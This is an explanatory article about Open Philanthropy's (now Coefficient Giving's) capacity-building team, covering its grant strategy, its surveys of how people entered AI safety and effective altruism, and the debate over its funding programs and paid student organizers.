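# Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team and its posts on bringing people into AI safety

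## The team and the strategy it set out in 2022 and 2023

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is an American organization that researches causes and advises wealthy donors on which grants to make. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Tuna recalled in a conversation published by Stanford PACS, a university center on philanthropy, that the couple decided against hiring their own foundation staff and worked with the charity evaluator GiveWell to create a separate project, whose research other donors could also use. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, according to its chief executive, Alexander Berger (2026).

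One of its teams funds capacity building, which is work that increases the number, skill or connections of people working on a problem. The team's posts call work on the problem itself direct or object-level work. For example, research into keeping advanced AI under human control is direct work, and running a summer course that trains students to do that research is capacity building. The team focuses on global catastrophic risks, meaning risks of harm on a worldwide scale. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* page lists advanced AI and bioengineering as its two main concerns. The team's grantees include 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, and many student groups at universities.

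The team's older names came from effective altruism (EA), the movement through which it recruited. EA tries to find and do what helps others most with a given amount of money or time. Longtermism is the view, common in the movement, that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. In a March 2022 update, Claire Zabel wrote as head of the "Longtermist EA Movement-Building" team. Open Philanthropy's page for the team gives its former name as "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)". In 2023 the team became Global Catastrophic Risks (GCR) Capacity Building.

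Zabel took over the area in early 2019 from Nick Beckstead, who had worked on it part-time. (Her Coefficient Giving profile page, *Claire Zabel*, dates her leadership from 2018.) Bastian Stern and Eli Rose joined her in 2020 and Asya Bergal in 2021. Zabel stepped down early in 2024, and Rose took over, at first on an interim basis (Berger 2024, *Introducing Open Philanthropy's New Leadership Team*). When the organization changed its name in 2025, it turned its focus areas into funds and divided the team's work between two of them, the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund. The staff, their structure and their work stayed the same.

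Zabel reported that the team committed about $17 million in 2019, $26 million in 2020 and $60 million in 2021. By March 2022 it had committed more than $65 million for that year, partly through a few unusually large grants. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Asya Bergal (2026) gave a figure of over $150 million for 2025 and a staff of 11, a third of Coefficient Giving's grantmaking capacity on AI. The staff grew about as fast as the budget. In 2021, four people, one of them new and half-time, handled $60 million, or roughly $15 million each. In 2025, $150 million across 11 people came to about $14 million each.

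### The 2022 update

Zabel's update starts from her experience that most longtermist projects worth doing lacked staff who shared their goals and suited the work, while money for them had become plentiful. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours had described a vast rise in funding from donors sympathetic to effective altruism. After talking with other funders, Zabel suspected that even more would come forward if they saw clear gaps to fill.

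When money is plentiful, grantmakers should spend less time studying each grant and more time looking for new ideas. Zabel judged grants against a "bar", the good that the last and least useful dollar of the longtermist budget would probably do. As the budget grows, that last dollar goes to weaker uses and the bar drops. Grants that once needed close study now clear it comfortably, and another week of study will rarely change the decision. Ideas that nobody had looked into may also clear it, but grantmakers need time to find them or think them up.

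The team also knew its regular grantees by then, so evaluating them again taught it much less than the first evaluation had. Its own research, including a survey of people in the field, suggested that past grants were bringing in promising people at a reasonable rate. So the team cut back on evaluation and opened programs people could apply to: undergraduate scholarships, early-career funding, grants for developing courses, and a request for proposals for outreach projects.

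Zabel judged these programs by "time-effectiveness", the good done per hour of work by committed people at the funder or the grantee, rather than by cost-effectiveness, the good done per dollar. Her example compares two ways of getting someone to change career. When the team funds 80,000 Hours, each career change takes a moderate amount of money, a little of the team's time and a lot of a career adviser's time. A scholarship takes a lot of money and a moderate amount of the team's time, but no adviser's time. The scholarship therefore takes more money per career change but fewer hours from committed people.

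If a career change takes *D* dollars and *H* hours, and an hour is worth *w* dollars, the full cost is *D* + *wH*. With invented figures of $5,000 and 40 hours for advice, and $40,000 and 10 hours for a scholarship, advice is cheaper if an hour is worth less than about $1,170, and the scholarship is cheaper if an hour is worth more. Zabel wrote that she would have liked a trustworthy rate for converting hours into dollars. Without one, she used time-effectiveness as a rule of thumb for a situation in which hours usually matter more than dollars.

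One reader understood Zabel to mean that the scholarships were worth funding when judged by time but not by cost. She replied that they passed on cost too. Advising did more good per dollar, but 80,000 Hours could not absorb much more money for it. The two measures would have led to different conclusions about the scholarships only if it could have absorbed vastly more at the same rate of return. She expected the distinction to matter more to individuals choosing what to work on. A person might mentor a few promising people on a low salary, or might run a large advertising campaign for a good piece of existing writing, which costs far more money but may achieve more with the same year of work.

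Zabel put little weight on how much money her team gave away. Among grants above the bar, she thought the best tenth did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the worst tenth, so a bigger total alone is weak evidence that the team did more good. She also thought that people who recruit for a living undervalue direct work as a means of recruiting. A new research result opens questions for others to work on, a new organization creates jobs for people who could never have founded one, and both make progress look possible. Recruiters who don't understand a field also struggle to persuade people to join it.

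Her list of mistakes is unusually frank for a funder. She had hired too few people too slowly, kept asking grantees for more information than was useful, and not argued hard enough for promising bets that had little evidence behind them. She had also spread herself and her team across too many projects. She attributed most of these mistakes to being slow to change course and, to a lesser degree, to a reluctance to face emotional pain and damage to her reputation. Her own team had been too cautious about hiring, but when a reader asked about the subject, she said she usually told inexperienced founders to hire more carefully, because many of them assume that a task will get done well once it is somebody's job.

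The first of the mistakes Zabel feared making was measurability bias, a preference for grants with impressive numbers or names attached. A grantmaker gains status when a program can report that it funded thousands of people or worked with somebody famous. The work she found most promising on reflection leaned toward helping a few exceptional people get more involved and settle the questions holding them back, which produces no such figures. She expected the danger to grow with the team, since she would have to rely more on metrics and less on her own knowledge of each project. A reader added that in a small community, a well-known name could come to replace investigation.

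This fear is hard to reconcile with the new yardstick. Scholarships and advertising save staff hours because they spend money in large amounts, which also produces large, countable results. Patient work with a few people takes up the hours that Zabel wanted to save. The update does not say how the team would weigh one against the other.

She also worried that grantmakers, herself included, can spend a lot of time on the most borderline applications, where the stakes are usually low because funding or rejecting a grant close to the bar makes little difference in expectation. Another concern was that she found herself flinching from the most pessimistic accounts of AI, such as those of researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), partly because her own work could do less good if they were true. She said that if the community's growth showed no sign of picking up within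 a year or two, she would become much more pessimistic about the value of much of the team's work.

### The surplus, the FTX collapse and the shortage of grantmakers

Eight months later the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder had been one of effective altruism's largest donors, and Zabel's update had pointed readers to an open funding round at the FTX Foundation's Future Fund. The collapse removed a large part of the surplus her reasoning depended on. This lowered *w*, because an hour is worth fewer dollars when dollars are scarcer, and programs that spend money to save time lost some of their advantage. The collapse also made her test unreliable, because a scandal that large could have slowed the community's growth whatever the team's grants achieved.

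By 2026 funding had recovered, at least for AI. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 for technical AI safety, security and field-building, $351 million in 2025, and being on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. The organization expects a further wave of donors and describes staff time as its main constraint. Its remedies resemble Zabel's. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its investigator, and one $10 million grant went through 12 days after the first conversation. A rough count in March 2026 found 30 to 60 people worldwide who investigate and recommend AI safety grants, and Coefficient Giving expected each new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in their first year.

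The complaint predates the boom, since Zabel wrote in 2022 that the number of grantmakers limited how much money could be granted. But grantmakers' limited time is now used differently. In 2022 the open call for applications was the way to save time, but in 2026 Coefficient Giving closed its open call on AI governance so that staff could find founders and help them start organizations that no applicant had proposed. This takes far more staff time per dollar, which the organization accepts because good applications never arrived for many of the gaps it considers critical.

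Some readers of its hiring appeals were unconvinced. One asked why well-known AI safety organizations still had room for more money if millions were going unspent for lack of a grantmaker. Coefficient Giving's side answered that some of them want other funders for independence, that some extra spending would do good but fall below its funding bar, and that other grantees had received money recently or were waiting in the queue. Only the last reason, and partly the one before it, reflects a shortage of staff. On this account, the shortage is real but smaller than the appeals suggest.

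### From effective altruism to particular causes

The 2022 update put AI safety recruiting first on its list of projects that might use tens of millions of dollars more. Within months, Zabel went further and asked whether recruiters should lead with effective altruism at all, in a memo she wrote for a retreat in July 2022 and published in June 2023 as a personal view. *EA and Longtermism: not a crux for saving the world* (Zabel 2023) addressed effective altruists whose priority was existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. A crux is a belief that a conclusion depends on.

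Zabel argued that ten years earlier, a catastrophe from AI had looked remote, and people needed an abstract argument about the value of future generations to make it a priority. By 2023, AI had visibly advanced, a growing number of credible people were raising the alarm, and COVID-19 had shown how badly respected institutions can handle a disaster. People who believe the danger is large and close don't need philosophy to want to prevent it, because it threatens them and everyone they love. Zabel asked her readers to imagine waking up with no memory of the movement and learning of the danger for the first time. She guessed that few of them would choose to recruit people by first teaching them a theory of altruism.

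She thought the existing approach was losing capable people who found it too philosophical or too focused on being a do-gooder. She also felt it was slightly dishonest to introduce people to a broad movement while hoping they would end up in one part of it. She proposed a medium-sized shift of effort for a few years, while keeping the effective altruism route strong.

Zabel reported that a large share of the people doing valuable work on existential risk had come in through effective altruism, and that she knew of few who had come in through talk of existential risk alone. This was the best evidence against her own position. Most recruiting had appealed to effective altruism, so one would expect most recruits to have come in that way, but she said the share was higher than she would have expected even so.

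Some commenters asked what recruits would do if priorities later changed. OllieBase suggested that if the movement had settled on one pitch in the early 2010s, when its clearest message was that good charities do enormous good, it might have taken much longer to notice AI. Jelle Donders made the same point about individuals, arguing that someone looking for the most important problem will move on from existential risk when it no longer is that problem, while someone recruited for existential risk has no particular reason to. This is a serious drawback if priorities are likely to change, but Zabel thought it unlikely that existential risk would stop looking important enough to justify a strong focus.

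Others thought Zabel had chosen the wrong replacement. David Nash expected that naming AI safety or biosecurity would attract more people, especially senior professionals, than talking about existential risk in general. A commenter writing as Arepo thought it was misleading to tell people that they might die and then work only on disasters that would kill nearly everyone, since a catastrophe that killed 90 percent of humanity would be just as deadly to most listeners. A researcher who signed as Vanessa was an example in Zabel's favor, because she had made AI risk her life's mission without being a longtermist.

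While Zabel was preparing the memo for publication, Berger called together a working group on the same question. Bastian Stern (2023) reported on the group in *Update on cause area focus working group*. In March 2023, Berger invited Zabel, Stern and James Snowden of Open Philanthropy, Max Dalton and Nicole Ross of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), Niel Bowerman of 80,000 Hours, and the philosopher Will MacAskill. They met only twice, partly because they had trouble finding disagreements that would affect any decision. At the end they filled in an anonymous survey, which they were encouraged to answer off the cuff.

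| Proposal | Answers from 0 (strongly disagree) to 10 (strongly agree) |
|---|---|
| Shift recruiting from effective altruism toward particular causes (here 5 means no change) | Mostly 6 to 8, with one 3 |
| Replace at least one of CEA's EA Global conferences with one on existential or AI risk | 7 to 9, mean 7.9 |
| Stop running EA Global, at least in its current form | 1 to 3 |
| Stop funding organizers of effective altruism groups | 1 to 3, with one 5 |
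| Fund promising AI safety community building generously | Seven answers of 7 to 9, one neutral |
| Run only conferences about particular causes | Three answers of 6 to 9, five of 1 to 4 |
| 80,000 Hours should be more explicit about its longtermist focus | Five answers of 6 to 10, two of 2 to 4, one neutral |
| Much outreach understates, in a problematic way, how far existential risk motivates it | Six answers of 6 to 8, two of 3 |

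So the group wanted more recruiting for particular causes without giving up the older kind. Stern thought members agreed on a new conference mainly because they wanted to learn by trying it, and that they differed on whether it would work as a permanent change. On average, they rated the damage FTX did to effective altruism's reputation at 4.5, where 5 meant moderate and 10 catastrophic. The survey recorded quick guesses from eight insiders and did not determine Open Philanthropy's strategy. Zabel's team planned to devote a larger share of its spending to particular causes, but Stern noted that this shift was already under way independently of the group.

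Readers objected first to the group's membership. Many members were or had been trustees or executives of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed both CEA and 80,000 Hours and was then under scrutiny from Britain's charity regulator. Nobody represented animal welfare or a major global health charity. One reader asked whether a funder should lead discussions about a movement's future at all, and whether "particular causes" was just a polite way of saying AI safety. An organizer from the New York group, which deals with hundreds of newcomers in person, feared that new organizations would replace local ones that had taken years to build. Another reader wanted a reply to the argument that recruiting for AI safety might do more harm than good, an argument Stern's report does not address.

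The answers in favor of 80,000 Hours staying low-key drew the sharpest reaction. One reader found it worrying that anyone could oppose more openness so soon after the collapse of FTX. The organization's web director replied that 80,000 Hours already put existential risks first in its ranking of problems and explained why there, but conceded that there was little about this on the front page or in the career guide. The director later added text to both, which was the only visible result of the answers.

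In November 2023, *Tom Barnes's Quick takes* listed the team's new name among the signs that organizations were dropping longtermism in favor of catastrophic risk. Barnes guessed that public relations explained nearly all of the shift. He thought the new label obscured a distinction that matters to longtermists, between disasters from which humanity recovers and those from which it never does. Zabel answered that public relations was not her main reason. She had circulated her memo in the summer of 2022, before FTX collapsed, and her growing expectation that powerful AI would arrive soon had since strengthened her preference for the new term. David Moss of the research group Rethink Priorities said in the same discussion that he knew of no study directly testing which message works better, although such a study was clearly feasible. His group was seeking funding to run one.

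Two years later, MacAskill (2025) argued in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that effective altruism should take on the whole transition to a world with human-level AI, including neglected questions such as the welfare of AI systems and the concentration of power. He accepted that Zabel's advice may have been right at the time but thought things had since gone too far in that direction. Zabel, speaking for herself, agreed with him.

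## What the 2020 and 2023 surveys found about how people entered the field

In 2022, Zabel judged that past grants were bringing in promising people, partly because of a survey her team had run between September and November 2020. Eli Rose, who designed the survey with her, published the results in a series of posts, *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (2021). The team wanted to learn which programs, writings and people had drawn respondents into longtermist work, so it could make grants that would bring in more people like them.

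People could take part only by invitation. The team asked well-connected advisers in AI safety, biosecurity and several other fields to recommend people whose careers looked likely to do a great deal of good. The rough test was whether the adviser would spend at least a few hours a year helping the person, and would give up a $150,000 donation to the adviser's second-favorite organization rather than lose that person from the field. Zabel then adjusted the list using her own judgment and a few other opinions. Some of the advisers worked at organizations that the survey asked about, which Rose acknowledged as a possible source of bias.

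The team invited 242 people, and 217 (about 90 percent) replied. Rose guessed that the questionnaire typically took three hours, and the team offered each respondent $200 to keep or give to a charity. Of the respondents, 39 percent had a doctorate or were working toward one, and 61 percent had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities.

The team also wanted respondents who already knew effective altruism or someone in its circle, because others might find such a probing questionnaire odd. People who had reached AI safety without any contact with the movement were therefore unlikely to be invited, and the results cannot show how common they were. This limits the survey's usefulness in the dispute over whether to recruit through effective altruism.

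The team favored inviting people whose careers had come to look much more promising since mid-2017, because it cared most about what organizations had done recently. This worked only partly, as respondents had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas in 2015 on average, and Rose estimated in *Introduction & Takeaways* that most of the influence they reported dated from 2015 to 2018.

### How the team scored influence

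The team thought some respondents would do far more good than others, and it wanted to know what had helped the most promising ones. So it gave each person a weight representing the expected value of their career from a longtermist perspective. Two people of weight 100 counted as much as one person of weight 200. One adviser weighted all 217 respondents based on their career histories, their plans and colleagues' comments. Other advisers gave their own weights where they disagreed, and the team averaged the results. Most weights were below 100, and a few were much larger.

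Only the project staff and a small group of advisers saw the weights. Rose said that ranking people's careers this way "felt weird and risky" and stressed how much guessing it involved. People who had been in the field longer tended to get higher weights because they had had more time to do impressive things. Six respondents with close ties to Open Philanthropy all got the same weight, so the team did not have to rank its own colleagues.

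Rose then measured influence in four ways.

| Measure | What respondents did | Did the team suggest names? |
|---|---|---|
| Top factors | Chose the four things in their lives that had most increased the good they expected to do | No |
| Free-text mentions | Named anything that had mattered, large or small | No |
| Impact points | Rated each of 34 organizations, writings, groups and forums | Yes |
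| Top influences | Chose the best three from those 34 | Yes |

In the calculation of impact points, "slightly helped" scored 1, "helped" scored 3 and "helped a lot" scored 10, with the same numbers below zero for "hindered". If respondent *i* has weight *w* and gives an influence the rating *r*, the unweighted total is the sum of all the *r*, and the weighted total is the sum of all the *w* × *r*. In an invented example, a respondent of weight 50 says a program helped, and one of weight 200 says it slightly hindered. The unweighted total is 3 − 1 = +2, so the program helped on balance if the two people count equally. The weighted total is 50 × 3 − 200 × 1 = −50, so it did harm if the team weighted their careers correctly.

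For most influences, the two versions differed only moderately, but OpenAI scored much better on the weighted version because its employees tended to get high weights and to credit their employer. (The survey took place before a group of them left to found Anthropic.) The weights added less independent information for OpenAI, since working at a prominent AI company could raise both a person's weight and their opinion of the company.

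The choice between prompted and unprompted questions mattered more. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second when the question listed its name, and thirteenth or fifteenth when respondents had to think of it themselves. Local effective altruism groups, including student groups, showed the opposite pattern, ranking first or tied for first on the weighted unprompted measures and fourth or seventh on the prompted ones.

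One explanation is that people asked whether a named organization helped them will instead answer the easier question of whether they like it. Prompting can also remind people of real events they had forgotten, but only for the names on the list. Open Philanthropy had two further advantages, since respondents may have credited it for the programs it funded and knew it would read their answers with their names attached. Rose advised readers to mostly ignore Open Philanthropy's ranking.

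Some respondents also answered inconsistently. Among 50 whom Rose checked in detail, about a fifth had named an organization, writing or forum among the most important things in their lives, but chose another over it when picking their top three from the list. Rose saw no clear reason to prefer one measure, and recommended giving the four about equal weight and treating them all with some suspicion. The unprompted answers look like better evidence for a funder asking about its own grantees, since respondents at least had to come up with the names themselves.

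### What respondents credited in 2020

In the survey, the highest-scoring of the 34 influences received about 40 times as many impact points as the lowest-scoring, and none received more than a tenth of the total. Rose and Zabel had thought a larger gap plausible, with a few recruiting efforts over 100 times as influential as the rest.

This finding depends partly on the scale. A respondent could rate one helpful influence at most ten times as high as another, even if the first had changed their career and the second had only given them a pleasant weekend. The measures that count mentions count every mention equally. All four measures therefore understate large differences in how much each influence mattered to a given person. The scores also don't account for an influence's size or cost, so a small program with a middling score might still have been the best use of money.

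Among the 34 influences, organizations received 60 to 70 percent of the credit, writings 20 to 30 percent, and groups and discussion forums 10 to 20 percent. When respondents could also name individuals they had dealt with directly, organizations received roughly 40 percent, individuals 30 percent, writings 15 percent, and groups and forums 10 percent. On the top-factors measure, the only one that allowed individuals to be compared with organizations, a few people who had given advice or made introductions received as much credit as whole organizations.

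The influences that did well on most measures were 80,000 Hours, CEA, local and university groups, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote early, influential warnings about advanced AI, and Singer is a moral philosopher whose arguments about charity helped inspire effective altruism. Respondents reacted negatively more often to influences connected with the rationalist community, which grew up around Yudkowsky's writing on clear thinking, than to others, though they said some of them also did a lot of good.

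Respondents first came across these ideas at age 20 on average and thought 16 would have been the best age. Many wished they had known about them before choosing what to study. Rose took this as some evidence for outreach in high schools, but acknowledged that people tend to remember their younger selves as more like their present selves than they were. People who came across the ideas at 16 and disliked them were not surveyed.

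### The evidence on university groups

Student groups later became one of the team's most disputed areas of funding. About 70 percent of respondents (155 of 217) had had some contact with a local group, and they mentioned 66 groups in total. University groups received 64 percent of the impact points given to groups, or 76 percent with weights. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone received 44 percent, or 53 percent with weights. Rose rounded these figures to 65 to 75 percent for university groups and 40 to 55 percent for those four.

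These are shares of the credit that went to groups. Groups and forums together received at most a fifth of the credit among the 34 influences, so the four universities' groups received at most roughly a tenth. But when respondents listed the top factors in their lives without prompting, they named effective altruism groups more often than anything else on the list of 34.

A group could score highly without being well run. The four leading universities had some of the oldest groups, while some other top universities had none until 2016 or later. A fair number of respondents had founded or run the group they credited, and some said this was how it had helped them. Running a group may well deepen a student's commitment, but students who volunteer to do it are usually committed already.

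The survey also contains a crude comparison between universities. Relative to the size of their student bodies, MIT undergraduates appeared among the respondents about twice as often as those from Oxford or Cambridge. Yet Rose named MIT and Princeton as places where groups might have had much more impact than they did. If MIT produced so many promising people without an especially influential group, the kind of student that universities like these admit may explain some of what students elsewhere credited to their groups. The comparison leaves the question open, because it rests on about 15 MIT graduates and MIT students lean technical.

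### The 2023 results

The team ran a similar survey in 2023, and Asya Bergal published its main results in 2026. The 329 respondents included staff at AI companies, people at technical, policy and capacity-building organizations, and others early in their careers. Without prompting, they listed the four influences that had mattered most to their current path. Sixty percent named at least one program or organization the team was funding.

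| Influence | Respondents who named it in their top four (of 329) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and the smaller EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 4% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| The online course AGI Safety Fundamentals | 5 | 2% |

The 60 percent figure is the share of respondents who listed a funded program among their four answers. Someone who listed a partner, a natural curiosity, a physics degree and a call with 80,000 Hours would count, so the figure does not measure how much of their path respondents owed to the program.

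Bergal gave several reasons for caution. The team had found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organizations that do capacity building themselves. Respondents knew who was asking and may have had the team's grantees in mind. The answers mainly reflect events from 2020 to 2022. The team tries to correct for some of these problems when it uses the data, but the published percentages are uncorrected.

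The way the team found respondents could greatly affect the results. As an invented example, suppose 230 of the 329 respondents came from the field at large, where 10 percent would name a university group, and the other 99 came from lists of former group members, of whom 60 percent would. Then 82 people (23 + 59) would name a group, which matches the published 25 percent even though the true share in the field is 10 percent. Nobody outside the team can tell how closely the real sample resembles this one.

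The surveys' age limits their use for current decisions. Six people named MATS in the 2023 survey, when the program was about two years old. By 2026, Bergal counted it among the team's largest grantees, along with BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses on AI safety. The 2023 survey provides little information about programs that were just starting then, and Bergal says more newcomers now learn about AI safety directly instead of through effective altruism.

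Others have repeated the result without some of these cautions. 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI safety fieldbuilding*, in a section headed "Fieldbuilding works", cites the survey as showing that "over 60%" of several hundred people in the field named a specific project as one of the most important factors in their choice of path. The guide leaves out how the team found the respondents. 80,000 Hours is both a grantee and the survey's second most common answer.

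### What a comparison group would add

When survey respondents name a program as important, they are saying that it played a part in what happened. Its counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. For example, a student who joins a reading group, makes friends there and later takes a job in AI safety can truthfully call the group decisive. But if the student would otherwise have found the field through a podcast a few months later, the group's effect was to bring them in a few months earlier.

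The 2020 questionnaire tried to address this by asking respondents to think of siblings or classmates with similar abilities, and to name what had taken the respondents themselves beyond the "default outcome" for such a person. In effect, each respondent had to imagine a comparison group, and people are poor at imagining how their lives would otherwise have gone.

Rose called the survey "primarily data about success stories". It shows what share of people who entered the field credit a program. A funder needs to know how much a program raises someone's chance of entering the field. That depends on people the survey missed: those who took part and left, those the program put off, and those who entered without taking part.

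Rose did no significance testing because no question had more than 217 answers. A reader pointed out that each person had rated many influences, so ten ratings each from 200 people would give 2,000 data points and a better way to allow for differences between individuals. The reader is right about comparing influences with one another, because a person's tendency to rate everything generously cancels out when one compares two of that person's ratings.

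However, more ratings do not reduce a bias that all the respondents share, and unequal weights reduce the precision that more ratings add. When a few people carry much of the weight, a sample is only about as precise as a smaller one with equal weights. This effective size is roughly the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For an invented sample of 95 people with weight 20 and five with weight 400, the effective size is 3,900² / 838,000, or about 18.

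Similar surveys mostly produced the same ranking. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, which was open to anyone and about ten times as large, found that respondents most often credited personal contact with other effective altruists, the 80,000 Hours website, GiveWell and local groups. This list resembles the one from the invited sample, except for GiveWell, which matters more to people interested in global poverty. The ranking is therefore probably not a result of how the team chose its respondents, but both surveys rely on participants' own accounts of what influenced them.

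A later survey by MATS, a large grantee, has the same limit. It was sent to alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. Asked how the program had helped, 32 respondents chose better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger resume, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. MATS warned that its most engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to reply, and that respondents' views of the program's effect were no substitute for a controlled estimate.

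The most thorough outside check so far is *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), an audit of 17 AI safety training programs, including MATS and BlueDot, by an evaluation specialist new to the field. The audit found that no program had published results that compared its participants with people who did not take part, and that only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims.

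Thomas-Walters proposed using rejected applicants as a comparison group. Selective programs score their applicants, and those just above the cutoff differ little from those just below it, so a gap in their later careers is mostly due to the program. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 200 people just above the cutoff work in AI safety 18 months later, and 50 of 200 just below it. The program then accounts for about 10 of the 60, even if all 60 name it as a top influence. A program could make this comparison from its existing records and public career profiles, subject to privacy rules. Most cohorts are too small to give a clear answer on their own, so several programs would have to pool their data.

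Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, replied that its main aim is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible. It does not aim for every hire to depend on the program, though Kidd said many of its alumni would never have been hired without it. Thomas-Walters answered that the same comparison could measure the time to a first job. Another commenter, who had worked with the training program ML4Good, raised an objection that is harder to answer. The program exists mainly for its few best participants, who may achieve more than all the rest together, and a comparison at the cutoff covers only the weakest people it accepts. Some rejected applicants will also join a rival program, and the comparison then measures how much better one program is than the other, which understates what both achieve.

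Even a clean result would not show whether an employer would have filled the same job with someone equally good. Evaluators would have to ask employers about that. University groups are harder to study because they usually admit anyone who turns up, so they have no admissions cutoff. A study would have to compare similar universities, or the same university before and after a group began.

According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving has evaluated MATS in detail several times but never published the evaluations. The team may therefore have better evidence than its surveys, but other donors and the people it hopes to recruit have to rely on what it has released.

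## The funding programs and the dispute over paying student organizers

Zabel's 2022 update defended open programs as a way to save staff time. The oldest program funds individuals. The team launched it in 2020 as early-career funding for people who wanted to improve the long-term future, and Open Philanthropy described it as mainly for graduate study. A separate scholarship covered biosecurity. Open Philanthropy's *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future* lists about $1.77 million in awards from February 2021, spread over two years.

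Open Philanthropy later merged the biosecurity scholarship into the program, opened it to people further along in their careers and renamed it career development and transition funding. The new terms partly reflected existing practice, since the team was already paying for more than degrees. Under Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*, people in any country can apply for funding for a degree, an unpaid internship, a professional certificate or a few months of independent study. Its examples range from a final-year undergraduate seeking a doctorate in machine learning to a professor seeking a year's sabbatical to explore AI safety. Applicants write a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, and the team aims to answer within six weeks. Good Ventures' *Support for Career Development and Transitions* gives the total for 2022 to 2025 as about $7.5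 million.

The team may turn down a promising applicant who already has similar support, because it wants its money to make a difference. Coefficient Giving presents four past recipients. Alexandra Souly, a former Microsoft software engineer, took a BlueDot course, used her grant for a master's degree in machine learning and now tests AI models at the UK AI Security Institute. Bryce Cai, who had co-founded a biology software startup, planned to spend his grant on introductory AI safety projects but took an internship instead, which led to a full-time job evaluating AI models for biological risks. He estimated that without the grant he would have made the move several months later. That effect is believable for a small grant, but four successes chosen by the funder are weak evidence about the typical recipient.

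In July 2021, the team also began asking for projects. Bergal and Zabel (2021), in *Open Philanthropy is seeking proposals for outreach projects*, wanted programs for promising people aged 15 to 25, and ways to bring good writing, video or audio about the long-term future to large audiences. They hoped some programs would reach tens of thousands of people a year, welcomed budgets in the millions and set no limit on total funding. Their invented examples included a free summer school in Oxford for gifted high school students, a week-long course on effective altruism with a $20,000 scholarship, and a website that sent free books to students. They warned that young people could have bad experiences at such programs, that careless presentation could put off otherwise sympathetic people, and that scholarships could attract applicants who only wanted the money.

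Rose (2022) reported in *Open Philanthropy is still seeking proposals for outreach and community-building projects* that the team had received 94 applications after a year, about 24 of which had nothing to do with effective altruism or longtermism. Of the other 70, it funded 25, rejected 28 and referred 15 to two smaller funds. The grants came to more than $5 million, an average of at least $200,000 each. They paid for the quarterly magazine *Asterisk*, a summer program for competitive debaters, an essay contest about a book on existential risk, and translations into Portuguese and Japanese. Rose wrote that the number and quality of applications, not money, limited the program.

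In August 2022, Bergal and Zabel together introduced two fellowships. The Century Fellowship, which has since closed, gave a few people early in their careers at least $100,000 a year for two years to pursue ambitious projects. The University Group Organizer Fellowship paid people to run student groups at any university in the world and covered the groups' expenses. It replaced a program at CEA and accepted a wider range of groups, including ones about AI safety, forecasting and rationality. By April 2024, Open Philanthropy had recommended about $5.9 million for these organizers.

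### The two calls of August 2024

Rose and Bergal, in *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, announced one of the two calls that replaced the 2021 call. Transformative AI means AI that changes civilization at least as much as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution did. Coefficient Giving still runs the program and sorts the work it wants into these categories:

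| Category | What it covers | Example of past funding |
|---|---|---|
| Training and mentorship | Courses, fellowships, internships, bootcamps | ML4Good's in-person AI safety bootcamps |
| Events | Conferences, workshops, retreats, hackathons | A 2023 alignment workshop in New Orleans, hosted by the research organization FAR.AI |
| Groups | Regular meetups based on a place, a profession or a shared interest | None given |
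| Resources and media | Books, newsletters, videos, podcasts | None given |
| Other | Career advice, online platforms, shared offices | 80,000 Hours |

The call is not primarily for direct work. For example, the team might fund a mentorship program run by an academic lab, but is unlikely to fund the lab's research through this call. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that the line can be fuzzy and encourages applicants who are unsure to ask or apply. Organizations and individuals can apply at any time, for full-time or part-time projects. In 2024, the team expected to make most decisions within eight weeks; it now expects to take up to three months. The longer wait is consistent with the shortage of grantmakers that the organization describes.

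In 2021, the invented examples involved gifted teenagers and introductions to longtermism. The newer ones are a retreat for law students, a conference for economists and a reading group for machine learning engineers in New York. These projects would recruit people through their profession and their interest in AI, as Zabel had recommended in her memo.

The other call, Coefficient Giving's *Funding for programs and events on global catastrophic risk, effective altruism, and other topics*, covers courses, fellowships and conferences on most of the team's remaining subjects, including biosecurity and forecasting. Past grants of this kind supported the EA Global conferences and Condor Camp, a summer program for Brazilian students. Applying to the wrong call is unlikely to affect the outcome.

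### The case for paying organizers, and the critics of student groups

The fellowship for university organizers caused far more argument than the larger calls. Zabel, who wrote the 2022 announcement's explanation of the pay, argued that organizers do demanding work because they have to lead discussions with very bright students, mentor their peers and manage events without a full-time manager. She had also heard of promising people who turned away from this work because the pay was low. The team's surveys suggested that student groups mattered and that some did much better than others, even among those at top universities.

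Zabel was fairly confident that raising an organizer's pay from $20 to $35 an hour would be worth it if the raise made a group 5 percentage points more likely to be very strong rather than average. For an organizer who works 15 hours a week over a 30-week academic year, the raise costs $6,750, so at a 5-point improvement the team would pay $135,000 for each additional very strong group. Bergal and Zabel did not know whether higher pay would have that effect, and called the raise an experiment worth trying for a few years.

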